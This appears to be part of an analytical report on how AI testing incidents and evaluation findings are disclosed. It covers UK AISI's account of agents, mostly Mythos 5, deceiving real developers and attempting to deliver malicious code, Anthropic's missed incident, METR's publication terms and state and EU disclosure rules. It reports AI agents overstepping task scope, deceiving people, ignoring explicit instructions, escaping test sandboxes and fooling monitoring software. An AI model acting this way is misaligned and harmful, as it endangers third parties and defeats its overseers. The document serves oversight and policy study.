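| Date | Who heard | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 4 August | GitHub (the website that hosts the project), the users the agents had contacted, other affected parties and the developers | What the agents had done |
| 4 August | The public | What happened, the likely causes and the planned security changes |
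| 1 October | The public | AISI had made the changes and was resuming most of its testing |
| 23 October | The public | How Mythos 5 had justified its actions, in separate analyses by AISI and Anthropic |

The private stage lasted a week, compared with 45 or 90 days for a software flaw. It could be short because AISI had ended the immediate danger by stopping the runs. AISI and GitHub still had to remove what the agents had left behind and tell the people involved, but nobody needed months to write a patch. Other testers also needed the news quickly because, according to AISI, open internet access and disabled filters were common in tests of this kind.

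AISI published its conclusion but withheld some details. The technical report replaced the names of people and accounts with labels, and only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the complete records. AISI also promised to share more as its investigation continued, without giving dates, and it did so even though nothing required it to.

In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. The institute had promised these three changes in August, so readers could check the second report against the first.

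### The wording of the August report

The records of the runs supported the report's most alarming claims. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and more severe than it had anticipated. By "new", AISI meant that it had never before seen a model deceive real people without anyone prompting it to. It also said that, in several cases, human vigilance had narrowly prevented a worse outcome.

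Some of the reassurance was equally well founded. AISI could say that no agent had broken out of the test environment, because AISI itself had given the agents internet access, and that the general public didn't have these models with the filters off. The second claim was narrower than it sounded, because Anthropic was already supplying Mythos 5 to selected partners without its usual hacking filters, as the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms.

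AISI wrote that the agents' attempts "were unsuccessful" and that it had found no resulting real-world harm. The main attempt did fail, but the technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, describes how a member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI's blog post mentioned that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" but left the specifics to the technical report.

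A weaker reassurance was that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 of its own past test records. Such records can reveal earlier incidents during testing, but they provide very little evidence of how agents behave when companies use them for ordinary work.

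AISI's choice of figures also made the incident look milder. It said that the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended, and 92% did. But nine of the ten bad runs came from Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. A reader could work this out from the numbers in the report, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later stated the nine-in-43 figure directly.

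Even the 21% figure is a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this again, because the runs were not independent trials. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material it left behind. A standard margin of error would therefore make the figure look more precise than it is.

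AISI contained the incident within an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been taking these actions since 25 July. The report gave both facts, though a reader who remembered only the one-hour response would have thought AISI was watching more closely than it was. AISI also called the test "a controlled evaluation", which is the hardest phrase in the report to defend because the agents were writing to strangers and AISI had no system for watching them as they worked.

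AISI was more candid about what had gone wrong. It said it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to think they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute also had some warning. On 21 July, it published its findings about cheating, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders four days later, so the institute had little time to redesign a test but enough to pause one.

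Press coverage kept most of the caveats. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately turned off the filters and allowed internet access, and that the institute did not know what the model had understood. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given this set-up. The trade magazine Civil Service World was less careful. A subheading on Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) said that the models "went rogue".

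### Whether the model knew its targets were real

In August, AISI said the evidence was mixed, and that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

AISI's researchers returned to the question in October. Because a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, an agent periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately,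 they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them. In some answers, it also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on, and called this "motivated reasoning".

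The experiment doesn't settle what Mythos 5 believed in July, because Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and couldn't verify either. But they showed that what it believed matters less than it seemed to in August. Readers of the first report could take some comfort from the possibility that the agent thought it was playing a game. The October results suggest that it would rarely have stopped even if it had seen evidence that this wasn't a game.

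The results also support part of AISI's account of its own mistakes. An explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, while the facts alone had stopped it in none. Telling the agents at the start to leave outsiders alone might therefore have prevented much of the trouble, but testers can't rely on a rule that a model breaks about one time in eight.

AISI's August statement was accurate when it was published, because it stated the conclusion firmly and described the model's beliefs as an open question. The October report was more worrying because of experiments AISI ran after the August statement, so AISI was not releasing its conclusion in stages.

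AISI had also said in August that it didn't know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. By October it had tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic had meanwhile built a hacking task that models could solve only by going beyond the stated scope, and measured how often they did something severely harmful.

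| Model | Rate in AISI's scenarios | Rate in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

Both tests ranked Mythos 5 worst but gave very different impressions of the newer models. The rate clearly depends a great deal on the scenario, so part of AISI's August caveat still holds. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two October analyses differ on whether these models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

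### The incident Anthropic missed

Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, five days before AISI's report. It had searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems without permission. In these tests, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside testing company had left the connection open by mistake.

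On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident. The first search had missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and one of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacking a real target in January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no other serious ones.

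Anthropic also withdrew its explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. It now believed that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. The company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It said that wanting to disclose the incidents promptly had limited its early analysis.

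The wrong count did fairly little harm. Other companies needed to check their test environments whether there had been three incidents or four, and they could start in July. If Anthropic had waited until its count was complete, those companies would have lost about six weeks. The error mattered more to the victims of the January incident, who presumably heard later than the others. Even so, publishing three cases and correcting the number was better than holding back all four.

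The wrong explanation was more serious, because a company that thought Claude had been honestly confused might have concluded that clearer test environments would solve the problem. Anthropic's later experiments suggested that they would not, at least for Mythos 5, which stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Speed does not fully excuse this mistake. AISI took only a week to publish, and it left open almost the same question about almost the same behaviour. Anthropic could have published on the same day in July and said it did not yet know what Claude had believed. A quick search will sometimes miss a case, but a publisher in a hurry can still leave out explanations it hasn't had time to check.

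Outside review helped even before the reviewers reported anything, because Anthropic noticed the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to examine. AISI's count of ten runs is probably more reliable than Anthropic's first figure, because 122 runs are few enough for experts to check by hand. AISI is more likely to have missed something in its search of older tests.

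### An institute investigating itself

AISI designed and ran the test that caused the incident, then investigated it and wrote the report. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists the institute as the deployer, a role usually held by a company whose product has gone wrong. An organisation in this position has a reason to blame the model more than the test, and may also want the discovery to look important. AISI described the accident favourably, as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

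But blaming the model has drawbacks too, since AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. AISI still named both companies, gave the number of actions by each model, and admitted several mistakes of its own.

Anthropic bypassed AISI with Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the report. There is no evidence that the report was the reason, though the timing looks suspicious. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that Anthropic had not explained the decision, and that British officials saw it as part of a wider protectionist trend among American companies. AISI's October analysis also includes results for Mythos 5.1, with access to the model's full written reasoning. Anthropic would be unlikely to have allowed that if it had wanted to punish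 the institute.

Anthropic's separate analysis provides a partial check on AISI's. Anthropic has reason to blame the test and AISI has reason to blame the model, so their agreement that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly is more convincing than either report alone. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarised Anthropic's findings as "severe overreach and dishonesty", which suggests the company was not trying to excuse its product. But the two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their conclusions were not fully independent. They disagree on whether newer models are really better behaved, and Anthropic's explanation favours its products.

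Neither team is well placed to judge AISI's own decisions. In August the institute said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and that the two were still deciding what it would cover. By October it was giving METR the records of the runs and other access, but METR has published no findings. In contrast, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a brief investigation of OpenAI's July incident that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

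The scope of METR's review matters as much as its timing. The records of the runs show what the agents did, but not who at AISI decided to leave the internet connection open, or whether anyone objected after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. To find that out, METR would need internal messages and interviews with staff. Without them, its review would give an independent account of the model's behaviour, which two organisations have already studied in detail, but would not cover AISI's management.

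### The charge of advertising

Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures were a stunt to show off how powerful their models were. The suspicion has some basis, because a company that says its model broke into real systems is also telling customers that the model is good at hacking. AISI's report gave that impression government backing.

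If this was advertising, it had serious drawbacks for Anthropic. The company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It later withdrew the most flattering explanation of what Claude had done and replaced it with one that made the model look reckless. According to The Record, policymakers responded by asking about legal liability and how well companies contain their models. A customer choosing an AI agent would probably be more put off by its willingness to deceive people than impressed by its skill, particularly since the deception in AISI's test failed.

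The charge of seeking publicity is less plausible against AISI than against the developers, because AISI has no model to sell. AISI could have avoided the publicity by leaving out the model's name, but that would also have hidden that nine of the ten bad runs came from one model, which selected organisations were already using without its usual filters.

Anthropic's September report cites the incidents as a reason to support coordinated limits on the pace of AI development. The company already held that position, which gives it another interest in how serious the incidents appear. Outsiders can check at least part of its account because Anthropic released the full record of its own Mythos 5 incident. AISI has published only excerpts from the July runs, which protects the people the agents targeted but leaves METR as the main independent check.

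## METR's private reports and negotiated publication

METR can publish what it learns inside an AI company only on terms the company accepts, because access is voluntary and METR has no legal power to demand records. In 2025 and 2026 it worked under several arrangements. Its findings were often critical, but some of these arrangements let a company keep a result from the public without anyone learning that it existed.

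METR can avoid negotiating by testing models that are already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026. METR did three of them, all on Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. Such tests can't show how a company uses and supervises AI agents in-house, which METR needs to know to judge whether the company could lose control of them.

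METR takes no payment from the companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, one of its donors is UK AISI, whose July testing incident METR plans to review.

### The terms of the first Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Before publishing, it negotiated agreements with the companies, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), and then wrote a private report for each. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR made public, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary.

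The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. But a company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR acknowledged that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim.

The published findings were still alarming. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company tried hard to shut it down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of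 no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

These conclusions describe the four companies together. In November 2025, METR was already planning to combine assessments of individual companies into industry-wide reports (METR, 2025). Combining them lets METR use one company's secrets without exposing that company, but a customer or lawmaker can't tell from the conclusions which company has the weakest safeguards.

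Anthropic was an exception, because METR described a test there in some detail. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic may have let METR look more closely than the other three companies did, which would have given METR more weaknesses to report, so the account doesn't show that Anthropic had the worst monitoring of the four.

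### How silent withdrawal distorts the results

A hypothetical example shows what can happen when a company quietly withdraws. In it, METR measures how often the monitoring systems at four companies miss a planted attack, then repeats the test six months later.

| Company | Attacks missed, first round | Attacks missed, second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 40% |
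| D | 40% | 50% |
| Average of all four | 25% | 35% |
| Published average if C and D withdraw from the second round | 25% | 25% |

Every company has got worse by ten percentage points. But if C and D withdraw after reading their private second-round reports, the published average doesn't change, and the public misses the deterioration even though METR has published only true figures.

If METR could announce that two of the four companies had withdrawn, readers would see how little they could conclude from the 25% and would be less likely to be reassured by it. The two that withdrew, C and D, might have missed none of the attacks or all of them, so the average for all four could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%.

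Some readers would notice that C and D appeared in the first report and not the second, but they couldn't tell whether the companies had seen bad results or had never agreed to a second test. Readers of a first report have no earlier list to compare it with. Under the terms, outsiders would not have heard if a fifth company had started the 2026 exercise and dropped out, though nothing suggests that one did.

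Outsiders would learn little by asking METR's staff. In an account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns employees not to confirm even that they lack access to something. The rule is sensible, because if staff denied having one company's model and then refused to answer about another's, the refusal would reveal that they had it. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on companies. METR's silence reveals least when outsiders don't know whether it has a result, and these rules keep them unsure.

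A company's option to withdraw can also change a report even if the company never uses it. An evaluator might leave out an unflattering sentence rather than risk losing the company's cooperation and the evidence that comes with it. It is unclear how far this explains why METR held back some claims.

METR had good reason to offer easy terms in a pilot. A company that doesn't know how the tests will go is more likely to join if it can leave quietly, and the public may learn more from four companies on these terms than from one on stricter terms. Some companies might also withdraw for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff, and a public notice would make them look guilty. These arguments weaken once companies know what the exercise involves. METR wants to repeat its assessments periodically, which would at least make a missing company easier to spot.

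### Redactions that an outsider has checked

METR had accepted a different kind of company control when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, letting OpenAI review the report before publication. OpenAI had also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR (2025) said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

METR's Lucas Sato later said that METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before publication. He said that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions. That was useful to know, but readers had to take METR's word for it, and the missing checklist details would have helped them judge how far to trust OpenAI's assurances.

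Two months later, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had redacted for publication. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee to check some of the claims. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk and commented on the redactions.

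Readers can infer from a redaction alone only that the company wanted to hide something. The hidden text might be a trade secret, or it might be evidence against the company's conclusion. Suppose one redacted report in five hides such evidence, so a reader who sees only black bars should assume a 20% chance of it. Suppose also that an outside reviewer reads the hidden text, and endorses the redactions in 95% of the reports that hide no such evidence and, by mistake, in 10% of those that do.

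Out of 1,000 redacted reports, the reviewer endorses 760 of the 800 sound ones and 20 of the 200 unsound ones. Only 20 of the 780 endorsed reports, or about 2.6%, hide something that undermines the conclusion, compared with 20% of all the reports. The endorsement therefore gives readers much better grounds for trusting a report, even though they can't see the redacted text.

This works only if the reviewer can refuse to endorse a report. A reviewer who had to endorse all 1,000 reports would leave readers' estimate at 20%. If the company could veto a hostile review, an endorsement would still be informative, provided the reviewer hadn't softened the review to avoid a veto. But readers couldn't tell the 220 reports that the reviewer declined to endorse from reports that nobody had reviewed.

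METR has published unfavourable reviews. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. For an updated version of the review, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and to answers to more than two dozen questions.

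Anthropic nevertheless kept a veto over at least one later review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but changed no conclusions. The disclosure is reassuring about that review, but readers would never see such a disclosure in a review that a company had blocked.

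### Anthropic's newer terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't make all its safety evidence public, so outside evaluators would examine it and share reasoned conclusions. METR would publish the results.

The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended heavily on it. In the report, METR wrote that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up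 other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This meant releasing the details in stages, and Anthropic's reason for it was plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to any rival. However, METR warned that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

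In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued against asking for that much trust. Cotra accepted that outsiders must usually trust evaluators not to lie, but thought outsiders should be able to reach their own view on difficult scientific questions. The paper also argued that publishing the evidence would help rival companies copy each other's safety methods and make lenient evaluators easier to identify. Its example was METR's August report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of that report "is about as good as mine," whereas few readers of the November assessment could interpret the evidence as well as the evaluators could.

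METR's access corrected one misleading impression. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

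The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company privately thought was more likely too high than too low. But it stated plainly that Anthropic was below the threshold, without saying that the estimate was uncertain and close to it. British ministers had similarly repeated "remote" without the scientists' warning. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. The public learned this in November, about three months after reading Anthropic's more reassuring statement.

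Critics doubt that an arrangement like this can restrain a company. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also cited METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote this in September, and the November assessment has since shown that METR will contradict Anthropic in public. But Anthropic could tolerate that fairly easily, since METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do about a finding that threatened a major release, when its power to end METR's access would matter most.

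### Publishing a surprising result

METR thinks an evaluator should prepare readers for a surprising result without misrepresenting it. In a randomised trial it ran, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. In August 2025 notes on how it communicated this finding, METR (2025) said it tries to reduce predictable misunderstandings "without distorting results to fit our own particular worldview", and called this a tricky balance.

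METR published the 19% slowdown along with a list of things the trial did not show. METR wrote that, at one extreme, it could focus only on conveying the lessons it considered correct. An evaluator who did that might leave out the figure because many people would wrongly conclude that AI slows down every programmer. Publishing with caveats also suits an alarming test result, because the evaluator can warn against the most likely misreading when it releases the number, without waiting for the public to be ready.

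News reports sometimes omit such warnings. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment judged that Anthropic was *likely* improving its models about twice as fast on *well-specified tasks*. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) stated in its summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. The summary left out the disagreement among the staff, the uncertainty and the limit to certain tasks. Most of the evidence was redacted, so readers had little with which to check the stronger claim.

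### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees tell it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three had done.

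Korbak gave a different account. He said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

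Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation and the researchers say they don't know all of it. Both accounts may also be partly true. A researcher could sincerely think that METR needed a document to understand an incident, while the company's rules forbade sharing it. OpenAI is entitled to protect secrets, and METR's own staff work under strict confidentiality rules. But a company that invites an evaluator should tell its employees clearly what they may share. At least one of the three says he was dismissed over conversations he considered part of his work.

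The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. There is no public evidence yet that employees have become more guarded with METR. If they did, better publication terms would not reveal it, because METR can disclose that a company has redacted a passage but not that an engineer decided not to mention something.

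## Rules for deciding what is published, to whom and when

In most cases so far, developers, evaluators or officials decided what to publish after seeing the result. Lawmakers and researchers have tried to make some of these decisions in advance. California's rules are already in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states' rules require developers to report serious harm quickly, but an alarming test result can stay private for months if nobody has been hurt.

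### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

The fullest proposal is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts the system for reporting software flaws. It concerns "dual-use" capabilities, which pose a serious risk to public safety or security but may also help defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them.

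Whoever discovered a dangerous capability would report it to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally an office of the US government. The finder could be the developer itself, a hired evaluator such as METR, a government institute or an independent researcher. The coordinator would judge how serious the report was and pass it to those who could reduce the danger, such as cyber-defence officials or DNA synthesis companies. One agency would take the lead on each kind of danger.

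The coordinator would need legal powers to protect finders. A researcher who discovered that a model could work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime just by receiving the answer. Companies also worry that officials will leak their trade secrets. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a finder with no trusted place to report might publish too early.

In their invented example, a developer notices partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the US cyber-defence agency. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

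Anthropic's Project Glasswing began similarly in 2026, but the rest of the example now looks optimistic. Maintainers have patched few of the flaws Anthropic reported, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so defenders may have less than a year.

Under O'Brien and colleagues' plan, the public is told last, to give defenders as much time as possible before the news gets out. They accept that this works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. They also criticize existing arrangements for setting no reporting deadlines. But none of their seven recommendations sets a date for telling the public, so a coordinator could keep a finding private indefinitely without breaking any rule. Private notice of software flaws works because it comes with a publication date.

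### What governments have adopted

The clearinghouse in the June 2026 executive order handles software flaws, not reports on what AI models can do. The order's voluntary testing process produces such reports, but only on cyber capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to strengthen mandatory reporting, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had required developers to give the government certain test results.

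The government has adopted some other parts of the plan. CAISI can test models itself, as the proposal recommended, though on a small budget. The 2026 order also names the agencies responsible for cyber tests, but it names none for models that deceive people or act without human control. O'Brien and colleagues had singled out these dangers as ones that no agency was clearly responsible for.

They had also noted that neither employees nor contracted evaluators had whistleblower protection. California now protects some employees who report dangers, but lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California Legislature analysis, so outside evaluators may still be unprotected.

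### The state laws and the European code

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 27 March as the date of the final version of New York's law. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three laws impose their heaviest duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

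Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

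| Rules | Who hears of a serious incident, and when | What the developer publishes | What the government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at launch | Yearly anonymised summary of incidents, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The same | The same, from 2028 |
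| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit, with the framework and audit starting in 2028 | The same, by January 2029 |
| EU code | Relevant authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | Summaries of its framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The code sets no duty |

All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In Europe, a developer follows its first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

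Much of what the states receive stays confidential. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers amended the bill to remove these assessments from its public disclosure requirements. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

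The states' yearly reports to the governor and lawmakers combine incidents without naming the companies, so a customer could learn from them that incidents were becoming more common but not which model to avoid. New York and Illinois officials may add anything else they consider relevant to safety, which could include an alarming test result. None of these duties applies to UK AISI or CAISI.

### What counts as an incident

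California's legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond to any advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. But the law defines a "critical safety incident" mostly by the harm it causes. The definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

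A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The state laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, because nobody died, the known damage was tiny, and Mythos 5 was deceiving outsiders, not Anthropic.

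### Misleading statements and redactions

All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This could apply to a developer that releases its conclusion in stages. For example, a developer that knew its model greatly helped beginners make a weapon, but announced only "some improvement in scientific skills", would risk a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

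The ban exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair to a developer whose tests missed something. It would also protect some sincere but overconfident reassurances, like those British officials gave about beef, if a court found the belief reasonable. The ban applies only to developers, so a government institute could understate the same finding without breaking these laws.

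The state laws let a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An institute could follow the same standard. For example, it might write that it had withheld the laboratory steps because they would help an attacker, and that the main figure did not depend on them.

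The second part of that statement matters most to a reader, and the laws don't require it. METR negotiated the right to make such statements about Anthropic's redactions in October 2026. A developer that follows only the law can say it removed a trade secret without revealing that the secret was also the best evidence against its conclusion.

An independent auditor might notice improper redactions or misleading statements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire one every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must check compliance with the section of the law that covers redactions and misleading statements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the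 audit, so it can't quietly withdraw after unfavorable findings, as companies could from METR's first Frontier Risk Report. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed the rules, not what its models can do. Incident reporting falls under another section.

Standards for evaluators are less developed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside testing, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is measuring. The paper proposes naming three levels of access, from questioning the model to examining its inner workings. If an institute published its level of access, readers could judge how much a test might have missed, and an attacker would learn very little.

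### What developers promise

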